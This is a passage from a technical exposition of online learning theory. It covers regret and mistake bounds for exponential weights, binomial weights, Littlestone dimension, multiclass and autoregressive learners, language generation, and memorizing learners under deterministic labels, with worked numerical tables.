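This bound makes no use of how good the best expert is. Littlestone and Warmuth's analysis does, and it limits the expected mistakes to (ln N + ηM*)/(1 − e^(−η)). With a suitable learning rate, this leads to the second bound that Ben-David and colleagues state:

$$\text{expected mistakes} \le M^* + \sqrt{2M^* \ln N} + \ln N.$$

The learning rates depend on T or M*, which the learner may not know. In that case, the learner usually starts with a small guess, then doubles it and restarts whenever the actual value exceeds it. This increases the regret bound by a constant factor.

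### The numbers for 1,000 experts

For N = 1,000, ln N is about 6.9. The table applies both bounds to an example in which the best expert errs in 2% of rounds. The last two columns use the second bound, which is smaller here.

| Rounds | Best expert's mistakes | Regret bound using T | Regret bound using M* | Learner's expected mistakes, at most | Error rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 186 | 59 | 259 | 2.6% |
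| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,858 | 533 | 20,533 | 2.05% |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 18,585 | 5,263 | 2,005,263 | 2.005% |

Each time the number of rounds grows 100-fold, the first regret bound grows 10-fold, so the regret allowed per round falls from 1.86% to 0.19% and then to 0.02%. The best expert's mistakes grow 100-fold each time, so they soon make up almost the entire total.

The first bound uses a low learning rate, η ≈ 0.074, so an expert loses about 7% of its weight for each error. The second uses η ≈ 0.23, a loss of about 21%. At either rate, one unlucky round hardly affects a good expert's influence, but an expert that is wrong half the time soon has almost none.

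These figures are averages over the learner's random draws, but the learner is unlikely to make many more mistakes than average. If the draws are independent and the labels don't depend on them, a bound by Littlestone and Warmuth shows that the chance of more than 325 mistakes in the first 10,000 rounds is below 1 in 200.

Adding experts raises the regret bound surprisingly little. With a million experts instead of a thousand, the first regret bound for 10,000 rounds rises only from 186 to 263. If one of the new experts errs in 1% of rounds, the learner's benchmark falls by 100 mistakes, which more than offsets the increase of 77 in the bound. Over a million rounds, the benchmark falls by 10,000 and the bound rises by only 770.

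This suggests adding experts until one of them is perfect, but that fails if taken to the extreme. Rakhlin and Sridharan consider the class of all possible label sequences, which must contain the correct one. The penalty for such a large class is half of all rounds, so the guarantee is no better than guessing. (Infinite classes need a different measure of size, since ln N is then infinite.)

### When the best expert errs at most k times

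If the best expert errs at most k times in total, a finite mistake bound is still possible. The learner can predict by majority vote and remove each expert at its (k + 1)th error, so the best expert is never removed. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least one remaining expert errs too. N experts can make at most N(k + 1) errors in total before they are removed, so the learner makes at most N(k + 1) mistakes.

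For 1,000 experts and k = 1, that argument allows up to 1,999 mistakes, but a better learner makes at most 13. In *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (1996), Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues construct this learner by turning the problem back into one with a perfect expert. They replace each expert with variants that each reverse up to k of its predictions. One variant of the best expert reverses exactly the predictions that expert got wrong, so it is always right. The learner then runs halving on the variants.

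On an endless sequence, there would be infinitely many variants. The learner avoids this by considering reversals only in rounds where it makes a mistake. Suppose that with k = 1 it made 14 mistakes. Each expert would then have 15 relevant variants, one with no reversal and one for each of the 14 rounds, so the thousand experts would have 15,000 in all. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining variants, so 14 mistakes would leave none, because 15,000 divided by 2¹⁴ is less than one. But the variant that is always right must survive, so a 14th mistake is impossible.

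In general, the bound is the largest whole number q for which

$$2^{q} \le N \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{q}{i}.$$

The learner only needs to know how many of each expert's variants are left, which it can calculate from the number of that expert's errors so far, without listing the variants. These counts are sums of binomial coefficients, so the method is called *binomial weights*.

The next table compares this guarantee with a lower limit for all deterministic learners and with the average for exponential weights, again for 1,000 experts:

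| k | Mistakes an adversary can force on any deterministic learner | Bound for binomial weights | Bound for exponential weights, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 29 | 40 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 209 | 249 | 144.1 |
| 200 | 409 | 467 | 259.5 |

The lower limit on mistakes is 2k plus log₂ N, rounded down. Cover's two constants show where the 2k comes from. An adversary can contradict every prediction of a deterministic learner for 2k + 1 rounds, and one of the constants will still have made at most k errors.

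Randomized learners can do about twice as well when k is large. Filmus and colleagues prove that the best randomized learner's expected mistakes equal half the binomial-weights bound, plus a term that grows no faster than the bound's square root. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had tried without success to get within a constant of half. Filmus and colleagues show that this is impossible in general, using an exact formula for two experts:

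$$k + \frac{k + \tfrac12}{4^{k}}\binom{2k}{k}.$$

For k = 100, the formula gives about 105.7 expected mistakes. The best deterministic learner makes up to 201, and the expected number is about 5.2 more than half of that, 100.5. This difference grows with k.

On XOR, this factor of two was the difference between a 25% error rate and a 50% error rate, and Filmus and colleagues point out that anyone can achieve the latter by guessing. In the example with a 2% error rate, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 40,009 mistakes in a million rounds, while exponential weights makes at most 20,533 on average. The deterministic learner's regret is therefore at least 2% of all rounds, and this share does not fall over time.

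A bound on the total number of mistakes doesn't mean they will be spread evenly over the rounds. Filmus and colleagues show that, for large k, an adversary can force nearly as many mistakes as the best randomized learner's bound allows, within about twice that many rounds. With 1,000 experts and k = 200, the learner might therefore do little better than guess for the first few hundred rounds and then make almost no further mistakes. The bound also counts serious and minor mistakes equally.

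The learner doesn't need to know k for its mistakes to end. Weighted Majority with β = ½ doesn't use k, and it makes at most 2.41m + 24 mistakes, where m is the number the best expert makes. Its mistakes therefore end whenever m is finite. Filmus and colleagues also give a randomized learner that adapts to an unknown k and comes close to the bound for a known k.

Weighted Majority is no longer guaranteed to stop making mistakes if the best expert keeps making errors, however rarely. Suppose the best expert errs only in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. By the millionth round it has made seven errors, and Weighted Majority has made at most 40 mistakes. Each further tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds two or three to this bound, so the bound grows without limit even though the error rate shrinks toward zero.

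If every expert keeps erring in about 2% of rounds, no learner can guarantee that its own mistakes will end. Suppose that all 1,000 experts are right in 96 of every 100 rounds, and that fair coin tosses decide the labels in the other four. In the long run, every expert errs in about 2% of rounds. Any learner, however it uses the experts' advice, is wrong in half of the coin-toss rounds on average, so it averages at least two mistakes per 100 rounds for as long as the sequence lasts.

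## The regret theorem for infinite hypothesis classes

The regret bound for exponential weights contains ln N, where N is the number of experts, so it gives no finite bound for a class with infinitely many hypotheses. Some infinite classes are still easy to learn. For example, the class of rules that output 1 on exactly one whole number and 0 on all others has Littlestone dimension 1, and the class of rules that output 1 on exactly three whole numbers has dimension 3.

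Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2009 that the Littlestone dimension governs regret as well as mistakes. For a class of finite dimension d, some randomized learner guarantees

$$\text{expected regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, d\, T \ln T}$$

over T rounds, whatever the inputs and labels are. No learner can guarantee less than √(dT/8). As before, the environment must fix each label before the learner's random draw.

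### Simulating every possible set of mistakes

The proof of the upper bound constructs a finite set of experts and runs exponential weights on it. For every hypothesis, the set contains an expert that makes the same predictions in all T rounds. A finite set can be enough because only T inputs occur in those rounds, and many hypotheses make identical predictions on them. But the learner doesn't know the inputs in advance, so it can't list the different sequences of predictions before the first round.

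Ben-David and colleagues list rounds instead. Each expert is a simulated run of the Standard Optimal Algorithm, together with a schedule of at most d rounds in which the run is supposed to make a mistake. In each round, the expert does the following:

1. It computes the Standard Optimal Algorithm's prediction from its own simulated version space.
2. It outputs that prediction, or the opposite label if the round is on its schedule.
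3. It treats its own output as the correct label and removes every hypothesis that disagrees.

The real labels have no effect on the simulation. They only determine how much weight the expert gets from exponential weights.

For rules with one special number, each schedule contains at most one round. If the inputs in five rounds are 7, 3, 7, 9 and 3, there are six experts:

| Scheduled mistake | Outputs on 7, 3, 7, 9, 3 | Special number of the hypothesis it copies |
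|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Any number except 3, 7 and 9 |
| Round 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 7 |
| Round 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Round 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | No hypothesis |
| Round 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 9 |
| Round 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | No hypothesis |

Together, these six experts copy all the infinitely many hypotheses. Two of the experts are useless because they give a number the label 0 and later give the same number the label 1.

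Every hypothesis h in the class has a copy among the experts. If the Standard Optimal Algorithm runs with h's outputs as the correct labels, those labels are realizable, so it makes at most d mistakes. One expert is scheduled to reverse the algorithm's predictions in exactly the rounds where these mistakes occur, so it outputs the same label as h in every round. In particular, the hypothesis that turns out to be best on the real labels has a copy. The proof thus uses Littlestone's mistake bound for the realizable setting, although the real labels need not be realizable.

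It remains to count the schedules. The number of ways to choose at most d rounds out of T is

$$N = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{T}{i} \le \left(\frac{eT}{d}\right)^{d},$$

so ln N is roughly d ln T. Putting this into the bound for exponential weights, √(½ T ln N), gives the theorem. For rules with three special numbers, the figures are:

| Rounds | Experts | Regret bound for this learner | Regret no learner can guarantee to beat |
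|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 359 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4,453 | 612 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 51,706 | 6,124 |

The regret bound per round falls from 3.6% to 0.05%. The gap between the last two columns widens slowly, because only the upper bound contains a logarithm of T.

### Coin tosses along a shattered tree

The lower bound comes from an environment that tosses coins. Take again the four thresholds on inputs 1 to 3 that output 1 up to some cut-off and 0 above it. Their shattered tree has depth 2, with input 2 at the root and inputs 1 and 3 below it. Over 10,000 rounds, the environment proceeds as follows:

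- For the first 5,000 rounds, it presents input 2 and chooses each label with a fair coin.
- If most of those labels were 0, it presents input 1 for the other 5,000 rounds, because the two thresholds that output 0 on input 2 disagree on input 1. Otherwise it presents input 3, on which the other two disagree. It again chooses the labels with a fair coin.

Any learner is wrong in 5,000 of the 10,000 rounds on average. In a block of 5,000 tosses, a rule that always gives the more common label makes about 2,472 mistakes on average, which is 28 fewer than half. Since the class shatters the tree, one of the four thresholds gives the more common label in each of the two blocks. That threshold makes about 56 fewer mistakes than the learner on average, slightly more than the lower bound of √(dT/8) = 50.

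The environment moves down a shattered tree of depth d, spending T/d rounds at each input and choosing each label by a fair coin toss. By Khinchine's inequality, always predicting the more common label in a block makes at least √(T/(8d)) fewer mistakes on average than guessing. Summing over the d blocks gives an expected regret of at least √(dT/8), so at least one sequence of labels causes that much regret.

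If the class shatters trees of every depth, the environment can present a new input in each of T rounds and label it by a coin toss. Some hypothesis matches all T labels, while the learner is wrong half the time on average, so the expected regret is T/2. Thresholds on the real line are such a class. Sublinear regret is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, which is also the condition for a mistake bound in the realizable setting.

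The coin tosses also rule out a general mistake bound for any class with at least two hypotheses, because even a learner that knows the environment's whole procedure and has unlimited computing power is wrong half the time. A better algorithm can reduce the regret, down to the lower bound, but no algorithm can guarantee that mistakes end when the labels are arbitrary. (The environment in this proof gives the same input different labels in different rounds, which a fixed target would never do.)

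Randomness in the labels does much less harm if the target is in the class. Ben-David and colleagues consider a target whose labels reach the learner with errors, each label being wrong with a probability of at most γ, which is less than one half. They count the learner's mistakes against the true labels. For a finite class of N hypotheses, the expected number is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{1 - 2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

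With 1,000 hypotheses and a quarter of the corrections wrong, the bound is about 52 mistakes, however long the sequence. A developer could therefore get many mistaken bug reports and still finish patching, if the errors are independent and the class contains the intended behavior. For infinite classes, d ln T replaces ln N, so the bound grows with the sequence length T. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable for rules with a fixed number of special inputs out of infinitely many, so noise can remove the fixed limit on mistakes even when the class contains the target.

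### Removing the logarithm

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) closed the gap between the two bounds in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, proving that the best possible regret is of order √(dT), with no logarithmic factor. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026) summarize the proof in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*.

The 2009 proof uses experts that copy hypotheses exactly, and the number of experts this requires grows with T. Approximate copies require fewer. For any fraction α, predictors can be drawn at random so that, for each hypothesis, the drawn predictor has a probability of at least (α/C)^d of disagreeing with it in at most αT rounds, where C is a constant. This lower bound doesn't depend on T.

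An approximation that is wrong in an extra 1% of rounds would be too crude on its own, so the proof moves through a chain of approximations, each four times finer than the one before. Two neighbors in the chain are both close to the same hypothesis, and therefore close to each other. At step j they disagree in roughly 4⁻ʲT rounds, and chance can separate their numbers of mistakes by about

$$\sqrt{4^{-j}\,T \cdot d\,j} = \sqrt{dT}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{j}}{2^{j}},$$

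ignoring constants. Finer steps involve more predictors, which is why j appears under the root, but the factor 2ʲ in the denominator grows much faster. The sum of √j/2ʲ over all steps is only about 1.35, so the total stays of order √(dT) however long the chain is.

### When the best hypothesis errs at most k times

A logarithm of T may look like a technicality, but it matters for termination. Ben-David and colleagues also had a bound for the case where the best hypothesis errs at most k times, namely

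$$k + \sqrt{2k\,d \ln T} + d \ln T.$$

This bound grows with T even if k is zero. With three special numbers, a million rounds and a best hypothesis that makes no errors, the bound is 41 mistakes, although the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most three.

Filmus and colleagues found a bound that doesn't mention T at all. The best possible expected number of mistakes is

$$k + \Theta\big(\sqrt{kd} + d\big),$$

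where Θ means that the true figure lies between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets. At k = 0, only the term in d remains, which is Littlestone's bound for the realizable setting up to a constant factor. If the best hypothesis errs in 2% of rounds, k grows in proportion to T, and the regret is of order √(dT) again. The realizable and agnostic settings are thus the two ends of one scale, and the guarantee that mistakes end holds for every fixed k.

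Filmus and colleagues derive the upper bound from the result without the logarithm in a few lines. Let M be the best expected number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee. An adversary needs only about 2M rounds to force nearly all of them, so replacing T with 2M in the regret bound gives M ≤ k + C√(dM) for some constant C. This implies that √M is at most √k + C√d. Substituting that on the right-hand side gives

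$$M \le k + C\sqrt{kd} + C^{2}d.$$

For deterministic learners, the optimal mistake bound is 2k plus a term of order d and another of at most order √(kd). The algorithm that achieves it extends the Standard Optimal Algorithm by allowing every hypothesis k errors and eliminating it on the next one. For each of the two labels, the algorithm calculates how many mistakes an adversary could still force if that label were correct, and it predicts the label with the larger number. Every mistake therefore lowers the number that remain possible. When k = 0, this is the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

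### More than two labels

When there are only two labels, knowing that a prediction is wrong reveals the right one. A program that predicts the next word of a text chooses among thousands of words, so ruling out one doesn't identify the right one, and the experts in the 2009 proof would have no way to determine what to output in a scheduled round. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence*, solved this by letting each simulated run read the real label only in its scheduled rounds and update its version space then.

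For any hypothesis h, consider the schedule of rounds in which h is right and the simulated run is wrong. Each update on these rounds keeps h in the version space and lowers the dimension, so there are at most d updates. The expert with this schedule therefore makes at most d more mistakes than h. The resulting regret is of order √(dT ln(T/d)), even with infinitely many labels. When there are more than two labels, the two branches at each point of a shattered tree can carry any two different labels.

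Hanneke and colleagues asked whether this logarithm could also be removed, and in October 2026 Ashkezari and Ben-David proved that it can. The optimal regret is of order √(dT) for any number of labels.

Their proof first shows that each hypothesis has many nearly good experts instead of one. A simulated run can update the first time it is wrong and h is right, or wait for the second such round, or the third, up to some number m. An update at any of these rounds lowers the dimension, so the run makes at most d updates and is wrong at most dm times in rounds where h is right. Larger values of m give cruder approximations but many more experts that qualify, as a chain of approximations requires.

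The second difficulty is that an expert can also be right when h is wrong. This reduces the expert's mistakes, but two experts close to the same hypothesis may then be far from each other, which breaks the chain. Ashkezari and Ben-David avoid this by analyzing a version of the game in which the learner is given each label's probabilities before it responds. An expert's extra correct answers then count against the reward of the learner's best response, which limits how far apart neighbors in the chain can be.

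### The cost of computing the predictions

The table for three special numbers had 167 billion experts for 10,000 rounds, each of which must run the Standard Optimal Algorithm. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) cite earlier work showing that for some infinite classes of finite dimension, no program can run that algorithm.

Many of the experts are also redundant. A class of 1,000 thresholds in a row has Littlestone dimension 9, so 10,000 rounds produce more than 10³⁰ schedules. Attias and colleagues remove experts whose outputs no hypothesis could produce, such as the two useless ones in the five-round example. Their learner needs only a yes-or-no test of whether any hypothesis fits a given list of labeled inputs.

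The number of experts left after t rounds is then at most on the order of t^v, where v is the *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension and can be much smaller. For thresholds that output 1 up to a cut-off and 0 above it, the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold outputs 0 on a number and 1 on a larger one. Over T rounds, the learner asks at most on the order of T^(v+1) questions. Earlier methods needed T raised to a power exponential in d.

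The regret is higher than with the Standard Optimal Algorithm because a learner that relies on such questions can make exponentially many mistakes in d, even in the realizable setting. The learner's regret is about √(T·2^O(d)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where O(d) means at most a constant times d. If the best hypothesis errs at most k times, another of their methods has a finite mistake bound that is exponential in d + k.

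A learner that doesn't know its hypothesis class in advance can't guarantee low regret if it can call a fitting procedure only a few times. Each call returns the hypothesis that best fits the data the learner submits. If the number of calls, Q, grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of rounds, the regret can be of order T/Q, even when the Littlestone dimension is 1. A developer who could retrain only a fixed number of times would be in a similar position. The regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, although far lower regret is possible for the class.

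### Learners that produce text

In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study how these bounds change for systems that build an answer one symbol at a time, as language models do. They consider a class of rules that each choose the next symbol from the text so far. Applying a rule M times produces a chain of symbols, and only the last one counts as the answer.

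If the target is in the class and the class has Littlestone dimension d, a learner that sees the whole correct chain after each round makes at most d mistakes, however long the chains are. When its answer is wrong, its chain first differs from the correct one at some symbol. The two texts are identical before that symbol, so the correct chain gives an example on which the Standard Optimal Algorithm chose the wrong next symbol, and that example lowers the dimension.

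A learner that sees only the final answer cannot locate the first wrong symbol, so its mistake bound can rise to order d log(dM), and for some classes it must grow in proportion to d log M. But for rules that compare a weighted sum of the last n symbols with a threshold, the bound is of order n² whether the learner sees the full chain or only the final answer.

When no rule in the class fits, Doron-Arad and colleagues obtain regret of order √(Td log M) from final answers alone, where M is the number of reasoning steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log M, so the regret bound rises by about 41%. The best rule's own mistakes are added to the regret, so the length of the reasoning matters much less than whether the class contains a good rule.

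A harder problem is to generate valid examples without ever being told whether they are valid. In Li, Raman and Tewari's *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026), a generator outputs an item, such as a sentence, in each round and then sees a new valid item from an unknown language. The generator may not output an item it has already seen, and an invalid output counts as a mistake.

When a generator's mistakes go uncorrected, a finite Littlestone dimension d keeps their number low but doesn't guarantee a fixed limit, even if the target language is in the class. With the target in the class, the generator makes at most on the order of d log(1 + T/d) mistakes in T rounds, and for some classes this rate is the best possible. With d = 3, the explicit bound is 40 mistakes for 10,000 rounds, 60 for a million and 80 for 100 million. A learner that predicted labels and received corrections would make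 at most three in all.

For some classes, a generator can make few mistakes over any period fixed in advance, yet have no guarantee that its mistakes will ever stop. Li and colleagues show this by dividing the possible outputs into separate finite blocks of growing size and letting each language exclude at most one item per block. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the generator can pick a large enough block and stay there, making at most one mistake. If it runs forever, it must keep moving to new blocks, because the demonstrations can use up any block it stays in. Each new block may contain another invalid item, so the generator may keep making mistakes indefinitely.

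If no language in the class contains all the demonstrations, Li and colleagues count the generator's outputs that fall outside each language and subtract the number of demonstrations that fall outside it. The difference is the regret, which for finite d is at most of order √(dT log(1 + T/d)). Whether the logarithm is necessary is still open. Suppose that 2% of the demonstrations are invalid in the intended language, which is in the class. The generator's error rate is then guaranteed to be at most 2% plus an amount that shrinks toward zero as T grows.

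When a learner predicts labels, finite Littlestone dimension gives both a mistake bound in the realizable setting and sublinear regret in the agnostic one. For generation, the first guarantee can hold without the second. Li and colleagues construct a class for which a generator makes at most two mistakes if some language contains every demonstration, but without that assumption its regret can be at least a third of the number of rounds.

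## A fixed target outside the class and a learner that stores its corrections

The proof that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √T gives the same input different labels in different rounds. If a program's intended behavior is a fixed rule, each input always has the same correct answer, even if no hypothesis in the class agrees with the rule on every input.

A fixed target makes a large difference even for two hypotheses that disagree on only one input. Lu shows that coin-toss labels on that input force regret of order √T. If the label is fixed, the learner can get the input wrong once, store the correct label and repeat it from then on.

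### Deterministic labels and the diameter of a class

*The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) studies targets of this kind. Labels are *deterministic* if a fixed function, which need not belong to the hypothesis class, gives every input its label. The motivation was that programs now receive so many features of each input that the features almost fully determine the label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detailed medical scan, which may be enough to determine whether the patient has a certain abnormality, although the rule that leads from scan to answer is too complicated for any hypothesis in the class to match.

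Both papers are mainly about *batch* learning, where the learner receives all its examples before anyone tests it, but the 2026 paper also has results for online learning. They depend on the *diameter* K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two hypotheses differ. Some examples:

- Rules that output 1 on exactly one whole number have diameter 2. The rules for 3 and 7, for instance, differ on 3 and on 7.
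- Rules that output 1 on exactly three whole numbers have diameter 6.
- Thresholds on the numbers 1 to 16 have diameter 16, because the lowest and the highest threshold disagree everywhere.
- Thresholds on all whole numbers have infinite diameter.

### A learner that memorizes

The learner picks one hypothesis h₀ before the first round and never changes it. It also keeps a list of every input it has seen, with the correct label. If an input is on the list, the learner gives the stored label. Otherwise it answers as h₀ would.

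With deterministic labels, this learner's regret is at most K. Its regret against any hypothesis h in the class rises only in rounds where h is right and the learner is wrong. In such a round the input must be new, because stored labels are always correct. The learner therefore answered with h₀, so h₀ and h differ on this input. They differ on at most K inputs, and each input is new only once, so there are at most K such rounds.

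The learner needs no random draws, even if an adversary sees each prediction before choosing the label, provided that no input ever gets two different labels. When the adversary contradicts the learner's prediction on a new input, h is also wrong, except on the at most K inputs where h₀ and h differ.

For rules with three special numbers, the regret is at most 6, however long the sequence, whereas the lower bound for arbitrary labels is 61 over 10,000 rounds. The proof also works if h₀ is outside the class. The rule that always outputs 0 differs from every hypothesis with three special numbers on just three inputs, so a learner that uses it as h₀ has a regret of at most 3.

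A learner that stores exceptions is improper, because its rule soon matches no hypothesis in the class. Being improper can be a large advantage in batch learning too. Ben-David and Urner found classes of VC dimension d for which an improper learner needs about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best hypothesis's error rate. Every proper learner needs on the order of d/ε². For ε = 1%, a proper learner therefore needs about 100 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

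Memorizing doesn't help when the diameter is infinite and the inputs never repeat. For example, a class might contain only the rules "always 0" and "always 1" on the whole numbers. Tossing a coin once for each number produces a fixed target, and the environment can then present each number only once. No stored correction applies to a later input, so the expected regret is again about 0.4√T, as in Cover's example. The same argument works for every class of infinite diameter because, for any number of rounds, the class contains two hypotheses that differ on at least that many inputs.

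### Why the diameter matters even for a simple class

The Littlestone dimension does not determine regret in this setting. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues show this with a class of Littlestone dimension 1. They divide the whole numbers into blocks of K consecutive numbers. One hypothesis outputs 0 everywhere, and each of the others outputs 1 on a single block and 0 elsewhere. If the target is in the class, a learner can predict 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the right block, and then make no more mistakes.

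If a coin toss fixes the label of every number and the numbers are presented in order, any learner is wrong half the time on average, and so is the all-zero hypothesis. But if the sequence is long enough, some block will contain far more 1s than 0s by chance. The hypothesis for that block then makes fewer mistakes than the all-zero hypothesis, by the difference between the number of 1s and 0s in the block. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues use this argument to prove that for long enough sequences every learner's regret is at least K/4, rounded down.

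Even longer sequences push the regret up to nearly K. With blocks of ten numbers, each block has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of containing only 1s. Among 10,000 blocks, at least one almost certainly does, and its hypothesis makes ten fewer mistakes than the all-zero hypothesis. The expected regret is therefore at least 9.99. A memorizing learner that follows the all-zero hypothesis never has a regret above 10, so for this class almost no improvement is possible. (The class has diameter 2K, or 20 here, but the all-zero hypothesis differs from each of the others on only K inputs.)

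The general regret theorem gives a better guarantee than the memorizing learner's bound when the sequence is short and the diameter is large. If each block contains a million numbers, the memorizing learner's bound is a million, while the theorem's bound for 10,000 rounds is 215.

The diameter matters less in batch learning. For a fixed VC dimension and confidence level, the number of examples needed grows with the cube root of K, up to logarithmic factors. The learner in that proof chooses the hypothesis that best fits its examples, then overrides it on every stored input, as a developer might retrain a model and add a list of hard-coded exceptions.

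### Endless mistakes with a regret of two

A fixed limit on regret is a much stronger guarantee than a √T bound, but the learner can still go on making mistakes forever. Suppose each rule in the class outputs 1 on one special number and 0 on everything else, the target outputs 1 on every multiple of 50, and the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The memorizing learner follows the rule for the number 7. After a million rounds it has been wrong on 7 and on all 20,000 multiples of 50. The best hypotheses, whose special number is one of those multiples, have made 19,999 mistakes each. The regret is 2, which is the diameter of the class, and it will never be higher. The learner will still be wrong on every later multiple of 50, because a stored label only corrects its prediction for that same input.

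Regret can be zero while mistakes go on forever. *Comparative Learning* (Hu and Peale, 2022) studies learners that are given some information about the target but no guarantee that it is in the class they are compared with. Suppose every hypothesis outputs 1 on all even numbers and can output anything on odd ones, while the target is known to output 1 on all odd numbers and can output anything on even ones. A learner that always predicts 1 has no regret, because it is right on every odd number and gives the same answer as every hypothesis on even numbers. If the target is 0 on all even numbers, the learner and all the hypotheses are wrong on every one of them.

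Hu and Peale show that regret in such problems depends on the depth m of the deepest tree that *both* classes shatter. Over T rounds, the best possible regret is at least m/2 and, for long sequences, at most of order √(mT log(T/m)). In the example with odd and even numbers, each class alone shatters trees of every depth, but no input can be the root of a tree that both shatter, so m is 0.

Memorizing corrections does end the mistakes when some hypothesis differs from the target on only finitely many inputs. If that hypothesis differs on r inputs, h₀ differs from the target on at most r + K inputs, and the learner gets each of those wrong at most once. This holds even if the r inputs keep coming back and the hypothesis itself errs infinitely often. The guarantees for a best hypothesis with at most k errors don't cover that case, because every repetition counts as a new error.

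### When there are only finitely many inputs

The interval example has only 16 inputs, so a memorizing learner makes at most 16 mistakes, whatever the target is. If it follows threshold 5 on inputs it hasn't stored, it makes at most four. The tester kept a threshold learner failing forever by alternating between 13 and 12, but can cause this learner to make a mistake on 13 only once. After that, only 14, 15 and 16 can still cause mistakes.

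The learner soon does better than every hypothesis in the class. If 1,000 inputs arrive with all 16 numbers equally common, threshold 5 is wrong about 250 times. The learner that follows threshold 5 but stores its corrections is wrong four times, so its regret is about −246. On XOR, which has four inputs, a learner that memorizes corrections and otherwise answers +1 makes at most two mistakes.

Having a finite number of inputs doesn't help much if the number is large. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible 100-character messages in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. A filter that stores the exact text of every spam message it missed would block only those messages, so a spammer could get past it by changing a word.

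### Enlarging the class

The alternative to storing exceptions is to enlarge the class until it contains the target. On 16 points there are 136 intervals, counting single points, and adding the rule that always outputs 0 gives 137 hypotheses. Since log₂ 137 is about 7.1, Halving makes at most seven mistakes on any target in this class.

For the interval from 5 to 12, four inputs can be enough to identify the target:

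| Input | Remaining hypotheses that predict 1 | Prediction | Correct label | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 of 137 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 13 | 48 of 60 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs 12 and 13 emptied the version space when the class contained only thresholds. Here they show that the interval ends at 12.

With so few points, memorizing is about as good, but on 1,000 points it is far worse. If the target is 1 from 301 to 700, even the best threshold is wrong on 300 points, and a learner that follows it and stores corrections must get each of those points wrong once before it stops making mistakes. Halving over all intervals makes at most 18 mistakes, because each correction also rules out answers on points the learner hasn't seen.

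But if the target is something other than an interval, such as two separate intervals, the class has to grow again. The table shows the effect of enlarging the class when there are 16 points. The last column gives the bound for exponential weights over 10,000 rounds with arbitrary labels.

| Class | Hypotheses | Halving's mistake bound if the target is in the class | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
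| Thresholds | 17 | 4 | 119 |
| At most one interval | 137 | 7 | 157 |
| At most two intervals | 2,517 | 11 | 198 |
| At most three intervals | 14,893 | 13 | 219 |
| All rules | 65,536 | 16 | 235 |

The class in the last row contains every possible target, but halving over this class can't generalize. However many labels it has seen, exactly half of the remaining rules output 1 on any new input, so the vote on that input is tied. The algorithm can only store the labels it has seen and guess on all other inputs.

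As with adding experts, enlarging the class can lower the error of its best hypothesis but raises the regret bound, so a larger class may give a better guarantee only over a long enough sequence. For example, if the labels are arbitrary, the best threshold is wrong in 3% of rounds, and the best interval is wrong in 2%, the interval class has the better guarantee from about 1,400 rounds on.

### Classes of growing size

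A learner doesn't have to decide in advance how large a class to use. Lu's learner works with an infinite list of classes, where the n-th class has finite Littlestone dimension dₙ. It runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm separately for each class and counts the mistakes each run would have made so far. In each round, it follows the run with the smallest value of this count plus n. It therefore uses a class late in the list only after the runs for earlier classes have made enough mistakes.

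If the target is in the k-th class, the learner makes at most (d_k + k)² mistakes. The run for that class makes at most d_k mistakes, so its score never exceeds d_k + k, and the learner never follows a run with a higher score. The learner therefore follows at most d_k + k runs and makes at most d_k + k mistakes with each.

The bound depends on how the hypotheses are divided into classes. For example, thresholds between 0 and 1 whose cut-offs have finitely many decimal places can be divided so that the n-th class contains those with at most n places. A cut-off with three places first appears in the third class, which has 1,001 members and dimension 9, so the bound is (9 + 3)² = 144. If every threshold formed its own class, each dimension would be 0, but a cut-off with three places could be as late as 1,001st in the list, and the bound would be about a million. Putting all the thresholds into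 one class would make the dimension infinite.

When the target is in none of the classes, Lu gives a regret bound that holds against every class at once. Against a hypothesis in the n-th class, the bound is of order (√dₙ + log n)√T, up to further logarithmic factors, so it is smaller for simple hypotheses than for complicated ones. If a class is not a countable union of classes of finite Littlestone dimension, no learner can guarantee regret of order T to any fixed power below 1, such as T^0.99, even with a constant that depends on the hypothesis.

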